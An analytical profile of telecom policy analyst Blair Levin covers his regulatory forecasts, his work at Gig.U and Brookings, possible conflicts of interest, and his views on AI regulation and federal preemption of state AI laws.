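His clearest wrong prediction was about T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint, which would reduce the number of national wireless carriers from four to three. Federal agencies approved the deal, but a group of states sued to stop it. Before the trial in December 2019, New Street told clients that the states were "more likely than not to win", according to Light Reading, because it thought the companies had defined the market badly and relied on economic arguments with little support in antitrust. On 23 December, Levin still thought the states had the better chance, though he called the case close, according to Fierce Network's *Cowen sees court blocking T-Mobile Sprint deal*. Cowen, another research firm, also thought the states were more likely to win.

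In February 2020 Judge Victor Marrero ruled for the companies. According to the law firm Weil (2020), he believed the companies' executives over the economists' models and doubted that Sprint could remain a serious competitor alone. He also rejected the states' argument that Dish, the planned fourth carrier, would be too weak to replace Sprint.

One wrong prediction about a case he called close is weak evidence against Levin's forecasting, and he had told clients he would reassess the case after the closing arguments. Although the states lost their lawsuit, later events gave some support to their argument about Dish. By Levin's account, the sale that Carr forced in 2025 essentially ended Dish's effort to become the fourth carrier. That does not quite prove the states right, because Dish might have lasted longer without the FCC's pressure.

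He was more accurate about what would follow the ruling. PhoneArena's *Here's why a telecom analyst expects neither the states nor T-Mobile* quotes him telling clients that an appeal was unlikely, and that if the states lost, their poor chances and political considerations would probably discourage them from appealing. *The Sprint/T-Mobile Merger Decision* (Williams, 2020) confirms that nobody appealed.

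Levin was also wrong about Gigi Sohn, President Biden's nominee for the fifth seat on the FCC, which had been split 2–2. When Biden renominated Sohn in January 2023, Levin predicted a committee vote that month and a full Senate vote soon after. According to Inside Towers' *NSR*, he reasoned that the Democrats now held the Senate by 51 to 49 and the odds favoured approval. But a few defections could erase a majority that small, and Sohn withdrew. Afterwards, according to Inside Towers' *Getting a New FCC Nominee Vetted and Confirmed Could be a Slog*, Levin thought it could take several months to get a Democratic majority, "if ever". It took until September, so he was right, though "if ever" also allowed for a much longer delay.

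His caveats about Sohn proved more accurate than the forecast. In Fierce Network's *Sohn’s FCC odds improve with new Congress, but there’s a catch*, he warned that the 2024 election was close and that controversial FCC orders usually end up in slow court proceedings. The Democrats got their majority with a different nominee, then lost their most controversial orders in court.

Levin seems proudest of his forecast about CBS. Its parent company, Paramount, needed FCC approval to merge with the film studio Skydance while Donald Trump was suing CBS. Carr said that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the FCC's review. Levin recalls telling investors that the FCC would not approve the deal until CBS paid. Paramount settled with Trump for $16 million in July 2025, and the FCC approved the merger later that month. This fits Levin's forecast, although Carr might have approved the merger without a settlement.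 Levin has had to change his method, because he now thinks that what he calls "the market for Trump's affections" decides mergers and that the usual measures of market concentration matter less.

Levin also makes yearly predictions in public. In January 2025 he predicted that tariffs would matter more than his host, Christopher Mitchell, expected, and a year later Mitchell agreed that he had been right. Levin's other prediction was that Trump or Elon Musk would declare the work of connecting everyone to the internet finished. Neither did, so Levin moved the prediction to the first quarter of 2026. It would be fairer to count it as a miss for 2025, since a forecaster can avoid being wrong about almost anything by extending the deadline.

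### Was Rosenworcel's term the least consequential?

In December 2024 Levin reportedly wrote that Jessica Rosenworcel, the departing Democratic chair of the FCC, had "the least consequential term as Chair in modern FCC history". Ted Hearn, who writes the column Policyband, publicized the remark. The criticism stung partly because Levin was a fellow Democrat who had helped run the agency.

*Assessing the Rosenworcel Era* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the verdict "harsh but fair" and argued that Rosenworcel had used her limited political capital on two orders that passed 3–2. One put broadband back under Title II, and the other banned digital discrimination, meaning unequal access to broadband service. Levin thought neither was likely to survive in court, because the Supreme Court had ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges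 deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Levin's FCC had filled the gaps in the 1996 Act while that doctrine was in force. Meanwhile, Congress let the FCC's power to hold spectrum auctions lapse and did not renew the Affordable Connectivity Program, a discount on internet bills for poorer households.

Rosenworcel did not answer Levin directly, but she defended her record at her last meeting the next month, insisting that "on every count we did the work" (Broadband Breakfast, *'Top Hits' From Jessica Rosenworcel’s Farewell FCC Meeting*, 2025). She considered the Affordable Connectivity Program her greatest accomplishment. It helped more than 23 million households at its peak, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rosenworcel Leaving FCC on January 20, 2025*. She also helped more than 17 million students get internet access outside school.

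The best defence of Rosenworcel is that she had a Democratic majority for only 16 months, starting on 25 September 2023, when Anna Gomez took the seat that Sohn had failed to get. Levin knew this better than most people, having forecast that Sohn would arrive much earlier. Even the AEI article says the delay was not entirely Rosenworcel's fault.

Hearn thought Levin's verdict might have been premature in 2024. By May 2026, in Broadband Breakfast's *Democrat Rosenworcel’s Progressive FCC Legacy Resides on Wikipedia*, he thought it had come true, because the courts had struck down both orders and Carr had undone Rosenworcel's programme for students. Levin's remark now looks right about which of her rules lasted, but it is less fair to what she did in the job. The discount mattered to 23 million households while they had it, and Congress was responsible for funding it.

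### Did a delay to federal broadband money help Starlink?

BEAD, a federal programme created in 2021, pays companies to bring broadband to places without it. After Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick changed the rules, which Levin says delayed the programme by a year. The administration says the changes saved about $20 billion, partly by accepting satellite service in places where fibre would have cost more.

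Levin had objected to the delay in January 2026. Musk's satellite service, Starlink, was already selling in rural areas, and he thought an extra year without competition from fibre could bring it hundreds of thousands of customers, "if not millions". He also pointed out that the department did not count satellite as broadband when it mapped places without broadband, but treated it as equal to a wired connection when it chose whom to pay.

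He returned to the argument in a webcast on 23 September. He called what Lutnick did for Musk "fantastic" and said Musk benefited "because he delayed the competition to Musk with fiber for a couple of years", with grant money mattering little. In January he had spoken of a one-year delay.

Hearn (2026) rejected this the next day in *Blair Levin’s Conspiracy Theory*. He wrote that the Biden administration had not connected a single fibre location in its 38 months in office after BEAD became law. Arielle Roth, the Trump official in charge of BEAD, had celebrated the programme's first fixed wireless connection, in Ogallala, Nebraska, ten months after being sworn in. He also noted that SpaceX, which owns Starlink, and Amazon's satellite business had together received barely $1 billion.

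Hearn's figure for the grants does not weaken Levin's argument, because Levin had said the grants were not the point. The 38 months are a better objection, because a programme that slow might not have produced much fibre in 2026, whoever ran it. But they do not show that a further delay was harmless, and a wireless link in Nebraska is not the fibre Levin was talking about. Delaying a competitor's subsidy almost certainly helps the company already in the market. Nobody in the exchange has shown how many customers Starlink gained from the delay, and Levin had said in January that the fibre was a couple of years away anyway.

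According to Hearn's headline, Levin claimed that Lutnick delayed the money "just to help" Starlink. The words Hearn quotes describe only what the delay did for Musk, although the phrase "what Lutnick did for Musk" certainly encourages listeners to think it was a favour. There is a good case that Musk benefited, but so far there is no evidence in the dispute that Lutnick delayed the money for that reason.

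### Gig.U

Levin's main project between his second FCC job and New Street was Gig.U, which he ran from the Aspen Institute. The National Broadband Plan had left open how to get companies to build faster networks when no national company planned to. Gig.U tried to do this by working through about three dozen communities around research universities.

University towns were a sensible place to start. The universities already used much faster connections than companies sold to nearby homes, and the students, researchers and small technology firms in the area were more likely than most people to pay for faster service. A university is also a large customer and often owns land and cables, so it has something to offer a company deciding where to build.

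The difficulty was the cost per customer. Suppose it costs $1,000 to run fibre past each home in a town. If 30 per cent of households subscribe, the company spends about $3,300 per customer. If the town can show beforehand that half will subscribe, the cost per customer falls to $2,000. If the town also opens its poles and underground ducts and issues permits quickly, so that passing a home costs $800, it falls to $1,600. The town can do all this without building or owning a network, which many towns could not afford and some state laws restricted.

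In North Carolina, where Levin had practised law, four universities and six nearby towns and cities asked companies for joint proposals in 2013. They chose AT&T the next year. Google confirmed in January 2015 that it would build in the Raleigh and Durham area too. It is hard to know how much of this Gig.U caused, because AT&T was also responding to Google in cities outside the project.

Gig.U's overall results are even less clear. Columbia Business School's biography of Levin describes the members as college towns "seeking to obtain" new networks, and the Brookings biography refers to "accelerating" them. None of his biographies gives the number of networks built or homes connected.

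Levin and Denise Linn put what he had learned into *The Next Generation Network Connectivity Handbook* (2015), a guide for local leaders who want faster networks. He and Reed Hundt had earlier written *The Politics of Abundance* (2012), which proposed using government policy to speed up private investment in communications networks and clean energy. Levin also led the writing of a report on broadband for refugees for the World Bank and the UN refugee agency. He worked with the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, on the Lewis Latimer Plan for Digital Equity and Inclusion.

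### Brookings and the posts that followed

On 6 October 2014 Levin became a nonresident senior fellow in a Brookings programme on cities. Nonresident fellows write and speak under a think tank's name but work mainly elsewhere. Brookings wanted him to study how the supply of broadband and the number of companies selling it affected city economies, and to advise cities on getting more broadband. The FCC was interested in the same question, and Next TV's *Blair Levin Joins Brookings* noted that Tom Wheeler, by then the FCC's chairman, was trying to override state laws that limited city networks.

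Levin's Brookings fellowship ended in early October 2025. In Broadband Breakfast's *New Street’s Jonathan Chaplin Joining Comcast* (2025), he announced that he was leaving after 11 years for a similar affiliation with the strategic technologies programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He wrote that he had enjoyed Brookings but also liked change.

He left New Street the following summer. He usually took the summer off, and on 18 August 2026 he announced that he would not return. (Neenan later dated the announcement to September, but two trade publications reported it in August.) In Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Policy Analyst Blair Levin Leaving New Street Research* (2026), Levin said he had enjoyed his dozen years at the firm but that it had "become clear" he should move on. Asked why, he referred the reporter to the end of Tennyson's "Ulysses", in which an old king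 sets out on one more voyage.

He joined New York University's Center on Technology Policy in October. On 2 November, Cablefax's trade news page, *The latest in*, reported that he had also joined Optimal Advisory as a partner and head of its Washington policy advice.

### Who else was paying him?

For most of this period, Levin openly advised investors and communications companies while writing and speaking for think tanks. Brookings' *Blair Levin CV* (2015) lists him as an adviser to "numerous communications enterprises" and to state and local governments from 2010 onwards. New Street's announcement of his hiring mentioned his continuing work for Brookings and Gig.U, and Brookings named New Street in his biography. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank where he sits on the board, says he advised private and publicly traded telecom and technology companies.

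An adviser who recommends policy under a think tank's name has a more direct conflict of interest if his client is a telecom company than if it is an investor. The company wants the policy decision to go its way, while an investor mostly wants an accurate forecast, whatever the outcome. New Street worked for investors but also offered to solve problems for telecom and cable companies. Jonathan Chaplin, who ran its US business when it hired Levin, left for a senior job at Comcast in 2025.

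His biographies mostly leave out the names of the companies he has advised. Brookings lists him as an adviser to "Case Commons, Volo, LEAD Commission, others", and "others" could include companies with a stake in what he wrote. Readers of his Brookings work would have needed the full list to check whether a client had changed his conclusions, though the omission is not evidence that one did.

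## What does he conclude about regulating AI?

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Levin and the technology writer Larry Downes published an article on AI regulation. *Who Is Going to Regulate AI?* (Levin and Downes, 2023) described governments competing to lead and to shape how AI would grow. Since then, Levin has mostly discussed regulation in the United States. He concludes that Congress has to write the rules or choose an agency to write them, and that neither the president nor the FCC can do so in its place.

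### Safety standards written by industry

He made his most detailed proposal in *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, July 2024), which he wrote with Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department were investigating whether deals between AI companies broke antitrust law. Wheeler and Levin supported the investigations but also wanted the agencies to tell rival companies that they could, and should, work together on safety.

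Some companies had already signed voluntary codes, such as the Rome Call for AI Ethics of 2020, whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican. Wheeler and Levin thought voluntary codes had two weaknesses. A single careless company can cause the harm that all the others are trying to prevent, and nobody can punish it. Their alternative had three parts:

1. The government supervises a process in which companies and civil society groups identify problems and write standards. They keep revising the standards, as the phone industry did from 1G to 5G.
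2. The market rewards companies that do better than the minimum.
3. Companies disclose enough for auditors to check what they are doing, and those that break the rules pay penalties.

The second part is the vaguest, because Wheeler and Levin don't say what the reward would be. The other two resemble the way the United States regulates stockbrokers, which is one of Wheeler and Levin's models. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body. FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, which takes public comments and can reject the rule. FINRA then inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A firm can appeal its punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

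FINRA can do this only because federal law makes brokers join. Another of their models, the industry body that sets standards for preventing blackouts, could not enforce those standards for decades. Congress changed that after the 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people. This supports Wheeler and Levin's case against voluntary codes, but it also means that their AI body would need a law from Congress. They don't say which agency would oversee it as the SEC oversees FINRA. Open models are a further problem because anyone with the skills can download and change one, whereas a stockbroker needs permission to trade. Wheeler and Levin mention this as a reason safety is hard, but they don't say how their standards would apply to people who change open models.

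They had a precedent for the antitrust problem. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies could share information about cyberthreats without much antitrust risk, because such information was technical and very different from information about prices or business plans. Wheeler and Levin wanted a similar statement for AI. Two rivals could then compare their methods for testing whether a model helps people break into computers, but would still be barred from agreeing on the model's price.

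An agreement to hold a model back is a harder case. If three companies promised not to release a model until it passed a safety test, they would be limiting what they sold, and Wheeler and Levin say that cooperation should not affect output. The 2014 statement covered only information sharing, and it did not bind courts or private plaintiffs. A standard that a federal agency had approved would probably be easier to defend than a private promise, which is another reason the scheme depends on government supervision.

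### Can the FCC overrule the states?

Congress did not create such a body, and the states began passing their own AI laws. Debate in Washington turned to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Levin told New Street's clients that the FCC could probably do little about the state laws, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI*. He wrote that under existing case law, an agency without authority to regulate something cannot stop the states from regulating it.

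The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had cited Section 253 of the Communications Act, which stops states from blocking companies that want to provide telecom services, and Section 332, which concerns the regulation of mobile services. Levin replied that, as far as New Street could tell, no state AI law blocked companies from providing telecom services or dealt with the regulation of mobile services. He also noted that the Senate had voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, so the FCC would be attempting what Congress had just refused to do.

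The case law comes from the fight over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow down particular websites. In 2017 the FCC under Ajit Pai repealed its net neutrality rules by deciding that Title II did not apply to broadband. It also barred the states from adopting such rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court uphold the repeal but threw out the ban on state rules, because the FCC could override the states only if it had the power to regulate broadband, and it had just given that power up. Levin says the FCC claimed no authority over broadband "except the authority to tell states that they can't" regulate it.

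The FCC's case for preempting state laws is weaker for AI than it was for broadband, because Congress never gave it power over AI. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, makes a similar argument in more detail. The Constitution lets Congress override state laws on interstate commerce, but only by passing a law. Public Knowledge also argues that AI falls outside even the loosely regulated category in which the FCC has put broadband.

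Carr went ahead anyway, telling a cable industry conference that the FCC was exploring whether it could block "heavy handed" state laws, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). The agency also raised the subject in an inquiry about state rules that slow the building of wired networks, asking whether it should eventually look at AI laws in the same way. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reported that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected.

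On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some BEAD broadband money. The order also required the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The FCC had to begin within 90 days after the Commerce Department published a list of the laws it objected to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Carr told a Senate hearing the next week that the FCC would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result. Commissioner Anna Gomez responded much as Levin had. She said that without a comprehensive federal framework "there is nothing for the FCC to preempt", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025).

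Levin first said he was not sure the executive order had any legal standing. By early 2026, he was telling the Institute for Local Self-Reliance that Trump's attempt would fail because it was "clearly unconstitutional". His first, more cautious position is better, because a president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order but can tell the Justice Department to sue, and the courts must decide each case.

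Levin's argument also works less well against the FTC, which has authority over AI companies when they deceive consumers. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement saying that federal regulatory schemes override state laws that conflict with them. The privacy group EPIC says the FTC has no power to preempt state law. EPIC may well be right, but its claim needs a different argument from the one that works against the FCC.

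### Where preemption stands now

As of late November 2026, the administration had produced the order, a list of recommendations to Congress, and the FTC's proposal, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It is unclear whether the FCC opened the proceeding Trump asked for.

Levin's legal prediction has held up so far, but Colorado and Utah have still pulled back on AI regulation. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, though he plans to reintroduce it. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change, but a lawsuit is expensive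 for a state even if the state would eventually win.

The main bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the people who use AI. In November Trahan proposed a "floor", which would let state laws stronger than the federal one survive. Levin says Congress has never passed a privacy law partly because of disagreement over whether a federal law should set a floor or a ceiling.

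Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia attacked the bill's three-year preemption clause at a conference on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, gave the companies' side. Some online safety laws require a service to check its users' ages but also restrict the personal information it would need to do so. This is difficult for a small company operating in fifty states, and a federal floor would not remove the difficulty, because the stronger state laws would still differ.

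Levin is more sympathetic to the states than he was in the 1990s, when he and Hundt usually favoured overriding them with powers that Congress had given the FCC. He still wants national standards for cybersecurity, but he now leans towards the states on much else and admits that he has no "unified theory" of which level of government should do what. This is partly because he admires the way people in Minneapolis protected their neighbours from federal agents. His admiration is understandable, but what they did is weak evidence of how well a state government would regulate AI.

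### The argument with Adam Thierer

Levin set out his priorities in the conversation with Adam Thierer about the 1996 Act. a16z, an investor in AI companies, arranged the conversation. The transcript is undated, but they probably spoke around December 2025, because Thierer mentions a House hearing on 19 child-safety bills and Levin mentions the executive order.

Levin and Thierer disagreed less about the law than it first seemed. Levin complained that Congress had overridden the states in 1996 by writing its own rules, but now wanted to block state rules without writing any. He compared this to the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, in which Groucho refuses to hear a man's point because it is new business, then refuses again because it has become old business. Thierer replied that Congress may deliberately keep a field clear of regulation. Levin agreed at once that Congress can do this, but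 said the FCC can't.

Thierer's best evidence that Congress should override state AI laws is the internet of the 1990s, which the states barely regulated and which grew enormously. He thinks more than a thousand state AI bills now threaten to hold AI back. Levin replies that the internet also needed a regulator to hold down the Bells' access charges. Both are right about the 1990s, and they disagree about whether AI has a similar bottleneck. Wheeler and Levin had suggested a possible one in 2024, when they worried about AI's dependence on a few cloud and chip companies, but Levin did not raise it with Thierer.

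Thierer also doubted that a single Democrat in Congress would vote to preempt any state AI laws. Trahan's bill already makes that look too pessimistic.

Levin would make protecting children the first priority in regulating AI. At the FCC he learned that harm to children was always the most powerful argument, and he thinks it is also a good one here. He relies a good deal on Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University who links phones and social media to depression among the young, though he acknowledges that others dispute Haidt's work. He told Thierer that national rules to protect children would be better than state ones, and added that many of the state laws Thierer wanted to displace were about protecting children.

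Electricity comes second. Investors seem willing to pay for data centres, but the power grid is a problem. Levin had noticed New Jersey voters blaming AI for their rising electricity bills.

His third priority, and the one he discussed most, is expertise. In the 1990s the FCC's experts could tell members of Congress which wording would cause trouble and which would work better, and could later correct the agency's own mistakes. "Who's the expert agency on AI?" he asked. He offered Thierer a deal that would abolish the FCC, which he thinks has "outlived its usefulness", move its spectrum work to NTIA, and create a digital regulator. He said Congress needs an agency that can keep adjusting the rules because it is very difficult to write a technology law that will last more than a year.

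Thierer answered that the federal government already has 411 agencies, and that Congress should make better use of them. Most of those agencies have nothing to do with AI, so the number adds very little to his argument. But he also mentioned the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, and said that many bills would give it and the department new authority. Levin objected that the existing expertise is scattered and has no mandate from Congress. If one of those bills passed, much of that objection would be met, and the two men would mostly be arguing about how much power the centre should have over companies.

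Levin's own views of the FCC raise a more serious problem for his proposal. He calls Carr's FCC the most "anti-free market" in his lifetime, because he thinks it favours companies that are friendly to the president. In early 2026 he also expected the Supreme Court to give presidents full control over agencies like the FCC. A digital regulator would face the same pressure. With *Chevron* gone, it would also have little room to interpret an unclear law. Congress would have to define the regulator's powers more carefully than it did in 1996, but Levin's case for a regulator starts from the fact that Congress is bad at this.

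### Does he want the FCC involved or not?

In 2026, a few months after offering to abolish the FCC, Levin told Fierce Network that the agency "could play a valuable role" in answering questions about AI. In the Institute for Local Self-Reliance interview, he said its first job should be to publish accurate, timely figures about the information economy, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for employment. He said that investors get better information than he ever had in government, although policymakers also make billion-dollar bets.

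The FCC's second job would be to work out what an economy dominated by AI needs from communications networks. Every request to a data centre travels over them, and Levin doesn't know what that will mean for the companies that run them. He would also have the agency ask about universal service, cybersecurity and children. He doubts that the FCC is the right body to act on issues affecting children, but thinks it should ask about them because nobody else seems to be doing so.

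None of this contradicts his argument on preemption, because an agency can collect figures and study its own networks without any authority over AI developers. His view that the FCC ought to be the government's most sophisticated agency on AI is harder to reconcile with his remark that it has outlived its usefulness. He would probably prefer to create the digital regulator, if Congress let him, and means his other proposals for the FCC as it exists, though he hasn't said so himself.

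### A national plan and a distrustful public

When Fierce Network asked whether the country needs an AI plan, as it once needed a broadband plan, Levin said, "I think so." He wants the plan to deal with problems before most people notice them. So far he has offered mainly a list of questions, which is also how he says he started in 2009. The list includes energy, because data centres need much more of it. He thinks China is far ahead in clean power while the Trump administration is stopping wind and solar projects already under way. His reasoning about the broadband plan implies that the FCC would be the wrong place to write an AI plan, which would need even more from other departments.

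Levin is not a booster of AI and expects a bubble and a bust, as with railways and canals, though he says his first use of ChatGPT impressed him as much as the first web browser and the iPhone did. His main worry about the politics of AI is that the public no longer trusts the people in charge. In 2011, Occupy Wall Street protesters put up a small memorial to Steve Jobs, and Levin thinks no technology leader today has that kind of respect.

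When investors asked Levin on a call why so many people were protesting against data centres, he said that people outside the industry see a bargain in which technology companies make the money while everyone else faces higher utility bills and wonders whether their children will have work. He recalled telling them not to be surprised if 85 per cent of people dislike that bargain.

He told a16z that about 75 per cent of the public was excited about technology in the 1990s, and that only about 25 per cent now thinks AI is positive. He names no survey for either figure, and they measure different things, so they are better read as his impression of public feeling than as data. He explains the difference by saying that the phone and cable companies worked hard in the 1990s to persuade people in Washington, while the AI companies now behave as though they don't need to.

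Levin says very little about the largest risks of AI. In 2024 he and Wheeler wrote of "frightening risks" and quoted a prediction that AI would soon surpass people at every mental task, but they did not discuss what would happen if people lost control of it. He also did not raise the subject in his conversations with a16z, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance and Fierce Network, where the dangers he named were mostly harm to children, cyberattacks, higher bills and lost jobs. Wheeler has since written, without Levin, about regulating the most advanced models in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Levin does not appear to have said anything publicly about AI regulation since he joined New York University in October 2026.
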